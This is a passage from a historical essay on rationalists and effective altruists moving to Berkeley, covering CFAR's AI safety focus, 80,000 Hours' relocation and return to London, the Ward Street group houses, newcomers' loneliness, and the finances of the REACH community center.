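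CFAR measured earlier commitment in one way, by recording whether people had been involved with rationalists or effective altruists before their first workshop. It credited 32% of those who had been involved with an increase in impact, against 14% of the others, a much smaller gap than in the invented example. So commitment of the kind CFAR recorded probably explains only part of the result. Keenness that people developed at the workshop could explain more.

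The wording of the questions may also matter. CFAR asked about moves "due to CFAR" and credited people with an increase only if CFAR had played a significant role, so someone inclined to give CFAR credit would tend to do so in both cases. Finally, about a quarter of the respondents were in the comparison group only because they had written too little for CFAR to judge. If those roughly 110 people also left out whether they had moved, the share of movers in the rest of that group would be about 11% instead of 7%.

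CFAR itself gave much the same warning, that people who were especially excited about rationality and effective altruism might be more likely to attend several events, to move, and to have a high impact. Its follow-up interviews were consistent with this. CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22, leaving out five whose paths it did not seem to have affected much. The 12 who worked directly on AI safety had all known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it had already been a major focus for eight of them. CFAR had recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived.

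Moving probably helped some people. Zolayvar credited CFAR's programs with a third of her progress toward being able to do important work, and other things in the Bay Area community with the other two-thirds. Her account is better evidence of this than the four-to-one ratio, though it comes from only one person.

### The turn to AI safety in December 2016

On December 3, 2016, between the two surveys, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) announced that CFAR's aim was now explicitly AI safety. CFAR thought that the main obstacle was how well people reasoned together about the problem, and that getting more people to endorse "AI safety" as a slogan would do little good. It would therefore try to improve thinking among the fairly small number of people working on existential risk. It would concentrate on AI students and researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality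 geeks" who wanted to understand how good thinking works. Salamon said that CFAR would teach general skills without trying to win people over to its own opinions about AI.

Many readers wanted CFAR to stay neutral between causes. Some of them agreed that AI safety was extremely important, and for that reason wanted CFAR to keep attracting people whom an open focus on AI might put off. On December 12, Salamon (2016) replied in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* that CFAR could still give participants all the information they would want, even if it led them to other conclusions, but that it was too small to serve every cause equally. Salamon also admitted having "goofed" with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization.

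In the comments, one reader wrote that CFAR had "played a very important role in attracting people to the bay", describing the process as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", and asked whether it would now be harder to attract people. One answer was that this would be fine, and arguably an improvement, if the people who did come were more relevant to AI safety. Another reader doubted that CFAR had mattered so much, since many people at the San Francisco meetup did not seem to have any connection with it, and added that the community's growth now came second to solving existential risk.

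The person who expected fewer arrivals and the first person to reply disagreed about whether the community was worth enlarging for its own sake, not really about what would happen. A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011, made the fullest case for breadth. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff taught mainly people who worked on AI risk, and socialized mainly with people who cared about it, they would be tempted to develop only the methods of reasoning that supported their own priorities. The lawyer had no objection to special seminars for AI researchers, but feared that CFAR was retreating into "a bubble of AI researchers". Someone replied that people can plan together more easily when each knows that the others are all committed to the same goal. This helps a research effort, but it doesn't address the lawyer's worry about who would notice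 if the shared goal were mistaken.

CFAR kept running its general workshops because, Salamon said, it valued having an independent rationality community and still needed the revenue. The five workshops in early 2017 came after the announcement, so the number of newcomers passing through probably rose at first. Settling the question would take a count of moves by year, which nobody seems to have published. At least two readers said they would stop donating or already had. But CFAR raised $759,829 in its 2017 fundraiser, slightly more than its target, and in January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it another $1 million over two years, according to Timelines.

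### The slump after going home

Some people came back from a workshop feeling worse about where they lived. A community organizer in Vancouver wrote on LessWrong that friends who had attended early workshops spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 and came back full of stories about it. They persuaded others to attend, including the organizer, who came home just as impressed. Then, the organizer wrote, "somehow our ambition transformed into depression." Attempts to recreate what they had seen failed because most of the group had decided that it could only exist in Berkeley, and as Canadians they could not easily move there.

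One reader replied that the organizer was confusing the atmosphere of a workshop with the city of Berkeley. People who lived in Berkeley had the slump too, the reader said, because the thriving community visitors remembered did not exist outside the workshops. The reader blamed CFAR for building intense friendships over a long weekend and then dropping them. Another reader agreed that the slump was real and regrettable, but said that any sufficiently good workshop or summer camp produces one, and knew of no one who had found a remedy.

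These two readers disagreed about whether CFAR was at fault, but if either is right, moving to Berkeley was a poor way to get the feeling back, since people there had jobs and saw each other on some evenings. A workshop was also an awkward place to decide to move. Commenting on *CFAR update and new CFAR workshops*, a person who had worked at CFAR for three years warned that people are vulnerable when they examine their own goals and values, and more so on an isolated retreat with clear differences in status. The comment was about the workshops CFAR has started running again, but the format is largely the same.

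The slump was not universal. A member of the New York group returned from a CFAR mentors' workshop determined to improve the group's ordinary Tuesday meetups, and within months had helped find a second meeting place and bring in several new people. In Vancouver, morale improved once members stopped treating Berkeley as the only place where a good community was possible. The organizer reported that the group was doing better than it ever had.

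## 80,000 Hours moves to the Bay Area and back

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, moved its whole staff from Britain to the Bay Area in 2016 and 2017. It went back to Britain in 2019 and has since written that leaving the Bay Area may have been a mistake.

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its founders started it in 2011, when they were deciding what to do with their own careers and could not find good advice on how to help the world. By 2016 it offered talented graduates in their twenties a free online career guide, workshops and some individual advice, based on research done alongside academics at the University of Oxford. It also introduced its readers to other effective altruists.

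80,000 Hours sent people into technical AI research but did none itself. In 2016 it gathered about 50 people who wanted to work on AI safety and found a researcher to advise them. In 2017 technical AI safety was its largest focus. It measured its success by counting "plan changes", cases where people told it that its advice had led them to switch to a path they expected to do more good.

80,000 Hours was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. The centre merged its other teams in the summer of 2016 but left 80,000 Hours autonomous. That August, the EA Newsletter (2016) described 80,000 Hours as "based in the Bay Area".

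80,000 Hours was very small when it moved. After several people left in 2015, it had regrouped around Benjamin Todd, the chief executive, and two colleagues, Rob Wiblin and Roman Duda. Peter McIntyre joined in the spring of 2016 to run workshops, and Jesse Avshalomov joined that summer to work on growth.

### The decision to move

The staff had already spent June to September 2015 in the Bay Area, taking part in Y Combinator, a program that trains and funds startups. During those months they decided to focus on online content instead of coaching, because it could reach far more people. In a September 2016 update, 80,000 Hours (2016) named the stay as the main reason its annual costs had risen by 60%, to £181,630.

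On May 15, 2016, Todd told supporters that the staff had decided to move and that the trustees had approved. The staff planned to be in the Bay Area by August and "fully moved by Oct", and their next step was to get visas. A footnote on LessWrong's wiki page about the region quotes the passage.

In the September update, 80,000 Hours said the Bay Area's talent pool and "ecosystem" should make it easier to grow quickly in the long term. The area had also become the most active hub for effective altruism, and the staff had many contacts among local technology startups through Y Combinator. These are mostly reasons a startup would give if it expected to expand. They don't include working near AI safety researchers, and they apply to San Francisco at least as well as to Berkeley.

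80,000 Hours (2016) gave a further reason for the move in its annual review. It thought it had switched priorities too often that year, and that having staff in different offices had made this worse. Avshalomov had also taken longer than expected to settle in, partly because of working remotely. It now planned for all full-time staff to work from one office in the Bay Area. This is a good argument for sharing an office, but not for choosing the Bay Area over Oxford.

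### When the move finished, and where the office was

According to LessWrong's wiki page, the move was complete by October 2016. That date comes from Todd's email in May, when the move was still a plan. In a second email, on August 23, Todd reported only that the staff had "moved to the Bay Area for the summer". That autumn, most of the team worked on a campaign to sign up students, largely at freshers' fairs, which are common at British universities, so some of them were probably back in Britain for part of the time.

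The most accurate account is that 80,000 Hours' staff began arriving in the Bay Area in August 2016 and finished moving in the spring of 2017. By December 2016 the organisation was describing the move as done, and it had an office again after a year without one. But its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists completing the move, which included getting visas for everyone on the team by April 2017, as one of that year's achievements.

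The city they worked in is less certain. 80,000 Hours did not name the location of its first office in either review. In December 2017 it wrote that it would open an office in central Berkeley the following summer, which suggests that the existing one was somewhere else. In 2018 senior staff spent a lot of time looking for an office in "SF". It is unclear whether the Berkeley office ever opened, so it is safer to say that 80,000 Hours moved to the Bay Area than that it moved to Berkeley.

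### Higher costs

80,000 Hours estimated in its 2017 budget that the move had raised its costs by about 25%, and that having an office added another 10%. The 25% increase would be roughly £90,000 a year for the larger staff it was planning.

| | Average full-time staff | Spending | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.2 | $283,297 | Britain, with a summer in the Bay Area |
| 2016 | 4.1 | $406,074 | Moving from August |
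| 2017 | 6.3 | $767,347 | Bay Area |
| 2018 | 7.9 | $1.4 million | Bay Area |

Most of this growth came from more staff and freelancers. Spending per full-time employee rose by about 23% between 2016 and 2017, which includes the new office, a pay raise and the move. The move may therefore have cost somewhat less than expected.

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours. One purpose was to raise salaries by about 30% "from previously low levels", to match those at comparable organizations in the Bay Area. The raise was partly a result of 80,000 Hours' move there.

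By that December, the staff had lived in the area for about a year, and rents had been rising by around 10% annually. 80,000 Hours reported that even after the raise, its salaries didn't easily pay for the kind of life it thought made people productive, such as living close to a downtown office. It wanted to raise them by another 20% to 30%, partly so that staff could afford housing in central Berkeley.

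### Hiring

The local talent pool had been the first reason for moving, but it produced the most disappointing results. Three people joined the full-time team in 2017. Brenton Mayer, a doctor from Australia, had accepted the job before the year began. Peter Hartree, a former employee, came back as lead engineer. Niel Bowerman had been on the team in 2013 and had since been assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. 80,000 Hours could presumably have hired all three without leaving Britain.

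Avshalomov is the best example of the kind of recruit 80,000 Hours had hoped to find. He came from Teespring, a Bay Area startup where he had led a team of about 20. But he left 80,000 Hours in 2017 because the role turned out not to suit his skills and interests.

80,000 Hours was not trying very hard to hire, so the Bay Area was not to blame for all of this. At the end of 2016 it planned to make no more hires for six months. Its 2017 budget had room for four new people that summer, but it hired only one full-time employee, toward the end of the year. Todd was managing almost as many people as he could, and the staff thought they could increase their impact more by improving what they already did.

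Pay was also an obstacle to hiring. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had serious discussions with five people about joining, and four were worried about the salaries until they heard about the raise. A bigger pool of candidates is less useful if the candidates cost more to hire, although 80,000 Hours suspected that it had also been losing people over pay in earlier years.

Hiring picked up in 2018, when Michelle Hutchinson joined as an advisor and Howie Lempel as a strategy researcher. The team, including part-time workers, grew from the equivalent of 9.3 full-time staff to 12.6.

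### Donors and researchers

The income of 80,000 Hours rose from $388,020 in 2016 to $1,989,462 in 2017. Half of the 2017 income came from Open Philanthropy in San Francisco, which had never given 80,000 Hours a grant before.

Open Philanthropy recorded its forecasts for the grant on December 16, 2016, about four months after the staff began to arrive in the Bay Area. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the move led to the grant. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had followed 80,000 Hours for several years. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the group's record of changing people's careers, and mentioned the Bay Area only when discussing salaries.

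Open Philanthropy also kept funding 80,000 Hours after it could have known that the organization was leaving. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours listed moving to London as a priority for 2019 and reported a further Open Philanthropy grant of $4.8 million over two years. Being nearby may have helped the two organizations get to know each other, but it was evidently not a condition of support.

One of Open Philanthropy's reservations about 80,000 Hours is fairly good evidence that personal contact matters. Many of the group's most significant successes seemed to have come from networking, which Open Philanthropy doubted could be scaled up. Wiblin, for example, met Ben Garfinkel, then a student at Yale, at an event there, and talked to him over dinner about the likely effects of quantum cryptography, which Garfinkel was thinking of studying. Wiblin later introduced him to a researcher at the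 Global Priorities Project, a think tank within the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Garfinkel got an internship there. They lived together for a time and discussed at length what Garfinkel should do next. He went on to study the politics of AI.

Garfinkel's case supports having some place where people can meet, since a website probably could not have done all that, but Oxford was already such a place. The dinner was in Connecticut, and 80,000 Hours attributed Garfinkel's close involvement in effective altruism to time spent in Oxford. Wiblin had advised him to visit either "the Bay or Oxford" to meet people.

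Most of the people 80,000 Hours advised did not need to visit its office. In early 2017 it stopped giving workshops and returned to individual coaching, which it called "in-person" advice but gave in Skype calls of 30 to 60 minutes. That year it recorded how 274 of its strongest coaching applicants had come to apply. Of these, 132 had responded to an appeal on its website and 62 came through effective altruism conferences.

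The people 80,000 Hours introduced its advisees to were scattered as well. One mentor for aspiring AI safety researchers was a doctoral student in Montreal. In its review for 2018, 80,000 Hours gave three examples of its most valuable recent plan changes, and two of them involved people who had gone to work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Some advisees did go to Berkeley, including to Stuart Russell's center, but 80,000 Hours could presumably have sent them there from London.

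### The return to London

*Our mistakes*, a public list that 80,000 Hours kept until early 2023, includes its 2016 move. In the entry, 80,000 Hours acknowledges "many benefits from being based in the Bay Area", without naming any, but concludes that "it may have been a mistake" to leave Britain. Hiring in the United States "wasn't obviously better", though the staff had expected it to be. They also thought they should have given more weight to where senior staff wanted to live long term.

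Judging by the reasons 80,000 Hours gave for returning, the main benefit it expected from the Bay Area had not clearly come about, and without that benefit, little outweighed its leaders' wish to move back. The two or three years there could still have been worth the trouble for the contacts alone, and the organization grew a great deal during that time.

A major reason for the decision was that 80,000 Hours concluded it would be a bad idea to have offices in both cities. Wanting everyone in one office had been a reason for the whole staff to go to California in 2016, and two years later it meant that everyone should go to London if senior staff were going.

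80,000 Hours was in a quite different position from MIRI, which ran projects on site and had few potential recruits. 80,000 Hours published articles and podcasts and talked to people over the internet. Its staff benefited from working beside each other but had much less need to work beside anyone else. London was also close to AI safety research, since DeepMind's safety team was there and Oxford was a short train ride away.

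The staff said they would have saved a lot of senior staff time if they had considered the question of two offices earlier in 2018, before searching for space in San Francisco. They nearly signed a lease on an office before deciding to move countries. Setting up in London then took perhaps 200 hours of Todd's time, though the staff were in their new office within about three months of starting to look.

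80,000 Hours still struggled to hire after moving back. In its 2020 reporting year, it made one hire and missed its goal of a net increase of 2.5 staff. It blamed mistakes in its hiring process and not prioritizing hiring enough, both of which had little to do with its location.

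## Housing near Ward Street, and newcomers who found themselves alone

While 80,000 Hours was settling its staff in the Bay Area, some residents of Ward Street in Berkeley were trying to fill the houses around them with other rationalists. They wanted friends and potential friends to live within walking distance.

### A street of friends

By the summer of 2017, four group houses had ended up close together on Ward Street. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had started one of them, the Bailey, about two years earlier by listing the people she especially wanted to live with and inviting them to form a house. She thought it had turned out very well. There was always someone interesting to talk to, busy residents often stopped to eat together, and the house had a dog, many whiteboards and its own confusing currency. Grace's experiences in group houses before she moved to the Bay Area had been mixed. She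 thought this kind worked better because the housemates came from one social scene and were likely to be "weird in compatible ways".

Grace now wanted a whole neighborhood. Her ideal was something like a college dormitory for adults, with private units around a central place where people could go when they wanted company. One person would mow all the lawns, someone would cook for whoever wanted a meal, and one excellent washing machine would replace five bad ones. She knew of very little housing like this, and acknowledged that there might be good reasons for that.

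The psychiatrist Scott Alexander advertised the plan on Slate Star Codex, a blog with many rationalist readers. In a July 5 notice quoted on LessWrong's page about the region, he called Ward Street "quickly becoming the center of the rationalist scene in Berkeley". He wanted to encourage this so that as many people as possible could live near each other and feel more like a community. A house on the street was about to become available, and readers could rent all of it or take one room and hope that two other people wanted the rest. Two weeks later, in *Classified Thread 2*, Alexander (2017) advertised four more houses, all owned by a landlord the group had found fairly reasonable.

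| Advertised | House | Monthly rent | Rent per bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 | 3 bedrooms, on Ward Street | $4,100 | $1,367 |
| July 20 | 5 bedrooms, next to the existing houses | about $5,500 | about $1,100 |
| July 20 | 4 bedrooms, next to the existing houses | about $4,200 | about $1,050 |
| July 20 | 3 bedrooms, a few blocks away | about $3,100 | about $1,033 |
| July 20 | 7 or 8 bedrooms, next to the existing houses, free in September | not yet set | |

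The houses were old and not especially well maintained. Together they had 22 or 23 bedrooms. Alexander estimated the local scene at a few hundred people, so even a complete success would have housed only a small part of it. Neither Alexander nor Grace seems to have reported how many rooms went to newcomers.

Anyone interested in the July 20 houses wrote to Grace, saying whether they already had a group to live with or wanted her to match them with others. She planned to start showing houses the following week. People who did not want to move yet could ask to hear about later expansion. The invitation was much wider than the one that had created the Bailey, since any reader who liked the idea could apply. Grace had enjoyed living at the Bailey partly because she had picked the residents, and an open advertisement would not necessarily produce the same result.

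Rationalists also found rooms through *Bay Area Rationalist Housing*, an undated online form where people entered their dates, preferred neighborhood and approximate rent. Everyone who filled it in could see the other answers. It also covered couches and guest rooms for visitors. Rationalists still filled houses this way after the Ward Street drive. *Rooms available in downtown Berkeley group house* (2023) advertised a six-bedroom house whose residents included effective altruists working at OpenAI and at Stuart Russell's center. Summer interns also stayed there, and would have met people working in AI safety at home as well as at the office.

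### Why a few blocks in Berkeley

The fullest discussion of where to live took place in the comments on Alexander's *To The Great City!* (2017), which announced his return to the Bay Area after four years of medical training in Michigan. One reader had lived in the region for a couple of years without making any local friends, and asked where all the interesting people were. Raymond Arnold, an organizer from the New York group, answered that people were supposed to move to the middle of Berkeley, and apparently to Ward Street, instead of San Francisco. He said he could count on passing strangers there in CFAR or effective altruism T-shirts.

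A few hundred people scattered across a region of several million would hardly ever meet by accident, but they might meet every day if they lived on the same few blocks. Ward Street was only about a mile from the office that MIRI and CFAR shared. Alexander said that he hated San Francisco, was trying to stay out of it, and mostly just liked the people in the region.

Berkeley was inconvenient for anyone with an ordinary technology job. One reader complained that there was "no sane way" to commute from Berkeley to Silicon Valley. Another replied that the best technology jobs were now in San Francisco, a manageable train ride away.

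Close neighbors could also help with children. In a comment on bendini's *The Craft and the Community* (2017), a parent described making significant sacrifices to move to Onward, a place with strong group-house norms. The couple expected that one of them could work full-time and the other part-time without paying for day care. The parent's husband was also setting up a homeschooling center in Berkeley, which he planned to open in about two years, once the current babies were old enough.

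Some shared houses had trouble because residents broke their promises. Arnold had seen several group houses where people left when living there no longer suited them, even if they had signed a lease. The others had to find a replacement or cover the rent, and after this happened a few times the house became so tense that newcomers did not want to move in. By 2017 some houses were writing into their agreements how long each person would stay and who would pay for an empty room. The problem also occurred outside Berkeley. A member of a rationalist project in Manchester, England, later reported that three housemates had left without notice, owing about £3,000.

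### What newcomers found

In the July 20 notice, Alexander warned that while some people found the community life-changingly good, others found it disappointing and hard to get into. He thought living on Ward Street might make the community easier to get into, but gave no guarantee.

The same warning had come up before. In December 2014 Arnold attended the Bay Area's winter solstice event, one of the midwinter celebrations that rationalists had invented. Over the previous two years, the New York group's ambitious projects had failed or worn out its members, all at about the same time. Arnold assumed that Berkeley, with so many more people, would be thriving.

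Loneliness was the theme of the evening. In Arnold's summary, quoted on LessWrong's page on the region, people kept arriving "running on a dream and a promise of community" and then did not find that community. Everyone was trying to get time with a tiny number of well-connected people, everyone seemed lonely and sad, and nobody knew what to do about it. Loneliness was also the theme of the 2015 event.

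This is one visitor's paraphrase, written more than two years later, and a solstice program is a poor measure of how many people are lonely. But the organizers lived there, and they presumably would not have chosen the subject two years in a row unless their audience recognized it. By July 2017 Arnold thought the description had become less accurate because people had worked on the problem, though some of the causes remained.

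bendini wrote that enthusiastic people made "the pilgrimage to Berkeley", went quiet on social media, and six months later did not seem like the same person. Their silence is weak evidence of unhappiness, because bendini was promoting Manchester as an alternative and people who now see their friends every evening may also post less. It was still a loss to the friends they had left behind.

In a LessWrong discussion, one person who had not felt welcome in Berkeley suggested three possible reasons. The person might have felt like an impostor among clever people, the locals might have been shutting newcomers out without noticing it, or the community there might have been half-deliberately limiting its size or maintaining high standards. The person thought the third would be defensible but wanted people to admit it.

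A Berkeley resident replied that newcomers could end up alone without any policy of excluding them. Many gatherings were private, and hosts with limited space invited the people they thought of first. Many events and many people's social lives were already full, so a new person could often get in only when somebody else dropped out. This was also uncomfortable for people already on the edge of the group, who had to work to stay in it.

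The same resident thought that people who lived closer to the Bailey probably felt more like part of the in-crowd. If so, a room near Ward Street helped whoever got one, but a newcomer who rented across town might have felt less included than if the community had been evenly spread out.

### How a growing community can leave people lonely

Readers of *To The Great City!* disagreed about the cause. One, posting as Reasoner, speculated that the Bay Area community had no clear measures of status, so people showed their status by being hard to reach. This would explain why organizers from other cities stopped organizing after they moved to the Bay Area, since holding public events there did not look impressive. Reasoner suggested that Alexander could change this by attending the Berkeley meetup every Friday.

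Arnold thought the well-connected people had full social lives. He did not think they were playing a game or were to blame. He estimated that a person has the time and energy to have four to seven close friends and to know another 12 to 30 people reasonably well, and he said most rationalists were introverts. For details and some possible solutions, he pointed readers to "How to build a community full of lonely people", an essay that a rationalist called Maia had published that May.

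An invented example shows how the shortage works. Suppose that 100 established members each have room for six close friends, and that a few people have left town recently, leaving 30 of those 600 places open. Twenty newcomers arrive, each hoping for four close friends, or 80 in all. If they look only to the established members, they can make at most 30 friendships. That is an average of one and a half each instead of four, and some newcomers may have none, even if everyone has been kind to them.

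But the 20 newcomers also bring 80 openings of their own. After they make 30 friendships with established members, they have 50 openings left. A friendship between two newcomers fills one opening for each of them, so 25 such friendships would give all 20 people the four friends they wanted. Each arrival therefore adds more demand than supply only for friendship with established members. Newcomers will still have too few friends if they cannot find each other, or if they came to Berkeley mainly to know particular people.

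Competition for the best-connected people is much harsher. Suppose everyone in a community of 300 wants to know the same ten people, and each of the ten can manage 30 acquaintances, Arnold's upper figure. The ten can manage 300 acquaintances in total, but the other 290 people want 2,900, so each of the 290 will get to know about one of the ten on average. More housing on Ward Street would not change this average, though it would affect who gets to know the ten.

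Arnold seems to have thought that much of the trouble came from whom people were trying to befriend. He said that spring that nobody was obliged to spend time with anyone in particular, but that if 300 people were not getting the connection they wanted, they were probably making some systematic mistake. Many were pursuing the same ambitious people who had been around for years. They also underestimated how much skill and effort it takes for adults in a city to make friends.

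Reasoner doubted that the number of friends a person can have was what limited the community's size, since big groups often gather around prominent people whom most members will never talk to. People are happy to attend a TED conference, for example, without a private conversation with Al Gore. This is a fair point about how large a community can get, but it would be little comfort to someone who had given up a job and an apartment elsewhere to have friends nearby.

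### Project Hufflepuff

Arnold's own attempt at a remedy was Project Hufflepuff, which aimed to make Berkeley a better community and was named after the Harry Potter house known for loyalty and hard work. In 2016 it had seemed to him that rationalists tended to lack reliability, comradeship and a willingness to stick with dull tasks, and that something about the community drove away people who had these qualities. In *Project Hufflepuff* (2017) he announced that fixing this would be his main focus once he arrived in the Bay Area. One reader thought it was a good idea apart from Arnold's move, which meant New York would lose an organizer.

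In a longer post, *Project Hufflepuff: Planting the Flag*, Arnold invited people to join a set of social experiments, without claiming to know where they would lead. The first was an unconference, a loosely structured meeting where participants do most of the talking, held on April 28, 2017, in the common space of the MIRI and CFAR office. After Arnold's opening speech, the participants split into four discussion groups and then planned what to do next.

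Arnold told them that it takes at least a village to save a world. He thought people working on ambitious projects needed others to look after them and do the unglamorous jobs, and that everyone needed to feel valued whether or not their work sounded important. He was about 85% confident of this, but said he was relying largely on intuition and comparisons with other communities. Welcoming people was also a reasonable aim in itself for a local group. Constantin (2017) argued in *The Craft is Not The Community* that a Berkeley community organization should serve the people who live in Berkeley.

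Arnold knew that such meetings usually lead to complaints, perhaps a month of enthusiasm, and no real change. One reader joked that the most likely failure was that everyone would read a book about community separately and do nothing else. Arnold hoped at least to give people a shared understanding of the problem, since some might behave differently once they noticed how they affected others.

Afterwards he judged that the unconference could have been run better but had achieved his main goals. It is much less clear that newcomers were less lonely as a result. The Welcome Committee mentioned in CFAR's newsletter was apparently part of the same effort. Nobody seems to have published how many people the committee met, whether they made friends, or how long it lasted.

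Another reader wanted something far more organized, modeled on Dutch student societies. In a slightly exaggerated version, new members would pass an interview and then attend eight weeks of social events, while the society found them a house and gave them a committee job. This would have solved the problem in the worked example, because people who arrived together would meet immediately. The reply was that rationalists tend to dislike this sort of thing and would disagree about how to do it properly. A falling-out would also do more damage in a formal society than among people who could choose whom to spend time with.

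By 2018 Arnold no longer saw Project Hufflepuff as the solution, though his view of the problem had not changed. In an introduction to the *Project Hufflepuff* posts, he explained that he now favored a "Public Archipelago", in which separate groups would each set their own expectations. His own group would still expect its members to become more conscientious and trustworthy. The archipelago was more realistic than trying to change a few hundred people at once, but it offered less to a newcomer who did not yet belong to a group.

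A commenter on Arnold's *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (2019) had "mostly given up" on the Berkeley community as a possible village, and thought that the people who had moved there were largely selected for being bad at living in one.

### People who were glad they moved

Other people got what they had come for. Grace loved her house so much that she wanted a whole street of houses like it. Alexander looked forward to rejoining old friends and described his years in Michigan as a little like exile, though he had liked his colleagues there. But he wrote this before he arrived, and he was not a typical newcomer because, as one reader remarked, everyone would want to spend time with him.

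The question was still open in December 2025, when the lead organizer of the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup, a winter gathering in New York, wrote *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* (2025). Lighthaven is a Berkeley conference venue that rationalists designed and run. The organizer, who often works at events there, described a composite of several real people who each moved to Berkeley after a wonderful weekend at Lighthaven.

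About half of the friends this composite person had made at the conference turned out to live in places like Austin, Seattle and New York. Others were in San Francisco or San Jose, a train ride away. He had to work and cook dinner, and the people he wanted to talk to were often busy. The organizer called this a pretty good outcome. Some other newcomers never became as involved in the community as they had hoped, and a few of them left with hard feelings.

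The organizer had loved a similar weekend in New York, but noticed that most of the people who had made it enjoyable lived in Boston, and moved to Boston in November 2019. This proved an excellent decision, even though the pandemic began a few months later. The organizer advised readers to find out where the people they liked lived before choosing a city. The author had a stake in the matter, since the essay also advertised the next New York gathering, but conceded that Berkeley had more rationalists than anywhere else and that some people should move there.

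Arnold, who had stayed in Berkeley, seems to have written the first reply. It endorsed the essay and warned that Berkeley was unusually professionalized, with so many competing ways to meet people that finding a community was sometimes harder.

The next reply came from someone who had been heavily involved in the rationalist communities of both New York and Berkeley. They said that moving had been "an incredibly good decision" socially, and that they were thriving as they had in no other city. They were getting more of whatever had drawn them to their first rationalist events. They also thought they had been lucky, and had heard that some people who arrived without a professional route into the community took years to find a good social circle.

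Temperament also mattered. The person from New York had an "unbounded appetite" for seeing rationalist and effective altruist friends, and in Berkeley could see them nearly every hour outside work. Someone like this can keep up with many more friends than the introverts Arnold had in mind, and so has more to gain from living near hundreds of potential friends. According to the reply, people who would be satisfied with a weekly meetup and a couple of Lighthaven festivals a year had plenty of options besides the Bay Area.

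## The Berkeley REACH community center

Much of the social life newcomers wanted to join took place in private houses. In March 2018 Sarah Spikes, a software developer, opened the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH, a community center that anyone could walk into. It had very little money, and its space consisted of a common room and some side rooms for work and overnight guests.

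Spikes had been involved with both movements since 2014 and had lived in Berkeley group houses since 2015. In 2017 she joined the Bay Area rationalists' Welcoming Committee, which came out of Project Hufflepuff, and newcomers to the area began writing to her through a community website. Most wanted to know how to get involved. She could send them links to the public meetups, but she thought the interesting conversations mostly happened at private events, and she couldn't invite strangers to other people's homes. She offered to meet them first so that she could vouch for them, but they rarely accepted, and she usually didn't hear from them again.

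The committee got larger open events to happen every few months instead of once a year, but several ideas for regular meetups failed, partly because nobody had a convenient place to hold them. CFAR's office had been such a place until the building began requiring badges. When Spikes started a weekly effective altruism meetup there in February 2018, her guests had to get past a gate that was sometimes locked, a locked door and a locked elevator.

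By then she had been thinking about a community center for two months. She wanted a place where people could hold events, work alongside each other during the day, drop in, bring their children to play, and sleep for a few nights while visiting. Her first idea, in December 2017, was to buy a decommissioned church, but she soon decided to start with a rental. She was working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where several colleagues liked the idea of a community center, but it did not fit her job or the centre's role as coordinator of a worldwide movement. She left in February.

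### The rooms below Event Horizon

The space she found was the ground floor of Event Horizon, a rationalist group house at 3045 Shattuck Avenue. MIRI and CFAR once had their office there. It then became a café where rationalists held regular meetups, and after the café closed somebody hastily turned it into four bedrooms. The house was near a train station and within walking distance of many members' homes. Raymond Arnold, who had moved from New York some months earlier, guessed that about 100 rationalists and effective altruists lived close enough to walk to each other's houses.

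Spikes paid the $4,500 rent for March and spent about $1,000 more on cleaning, snacks and office supplies. She also paid April's rent, which brought her spending to about $10,000 of her own money within two months. She later called the decision somewhat impulsive and attributed it to her years on a software engineer's salary, when she did not have to think about what things cost.

The center was soon hosting three to six events in a typical week, including effective altruism meetups, discussions of biological risks, meditation, game days and musical theatre karaoke. Katja Grace hosted days when people with independent AI projects could work in the same room. Most of the furniture was cheap and secondhand, and Spikes collected it in an old SUV that two members had donated. The plan to welcome children went least well, because noise carried in the small rooms and the adults who came to work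 or talk needed some quiet.

### How many people came

In June 2018, after about three months, Spikes reported that 3 to 10 people usually worked at the center during the day. Regular events drew 10 to 40 people, and the largest event, a launch party for the new version of LessWrong, drew at least 100, though it also used the rooms upstairs. The two guest rooms were occupied about 25% of the time in March, 60% in April and 75% or 80% in May. With only two rooms, the increase from March to May was a little over 30 occupied room-nights a month.

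She acknowledged that these numbers were weak. She had tried a spreadsheet, an online form and a paper sign-in sheet. The paper sheet worked best, but only when it nearly blocked the entrance, and she did not want everyone to meet an obstacle on arrival. In one week in late April she counted 50 visitors by hand. She may have counted some people twice, and she missed others because she was away on the weekend and on evenings without events. Nearly half of the 50 came to a single meetup.

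A comment on the *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update* (2018), which Spikes published that September, gave a count for a longer period. Visitors had signed in 909 times between April 26 and August 30, and about 300 different people had come. She guessed that people signed in on at most 80% of visits.

The log works out to about 50 visits a week, the same as her April count, or at least 63 if her guess about missing signatures is right. That is near the low end of the range implied by the June figures, which runs from 45 visits a week (three events of ten people, plus three people working there each weekday) to 290 (six events of 40, plus ten people working there each weekday). Either the higher figures described unusually good days, or far more than a fifth of visitors didn't sign in. The center was in regular use, but it was probably much quieter than the June summary suggests.

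### Making the rent

Spikes applied to the Centre for Effective Altruism for a community-building grant and learned in early April that she had not received it. She then turned to Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. Scott Alexander, Arnold and the blogger Ben Hoffman publicized the appeal, and in just over two weeks it reached its first goal of $2,500 a month. Together with guest-room income and one-time gifts, this barely covered the rent.

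In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000. Spikes suspected this might be illegal and planned to consult the city's rent board, but she had to decide on a longer lease by July 1. Two days before the deadline, Cody Wild, Tessa Alexanian and Arnold (2018) published *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH*. They put the shortfall at $900 a month for rent alone and $2,260 a month for the center's actual running costs. Moving somewhere cheaper would not be quick. A house would need a city permit, which could take five to eight months at best, and cheaper commercial spaces usually required leases of three to five years.

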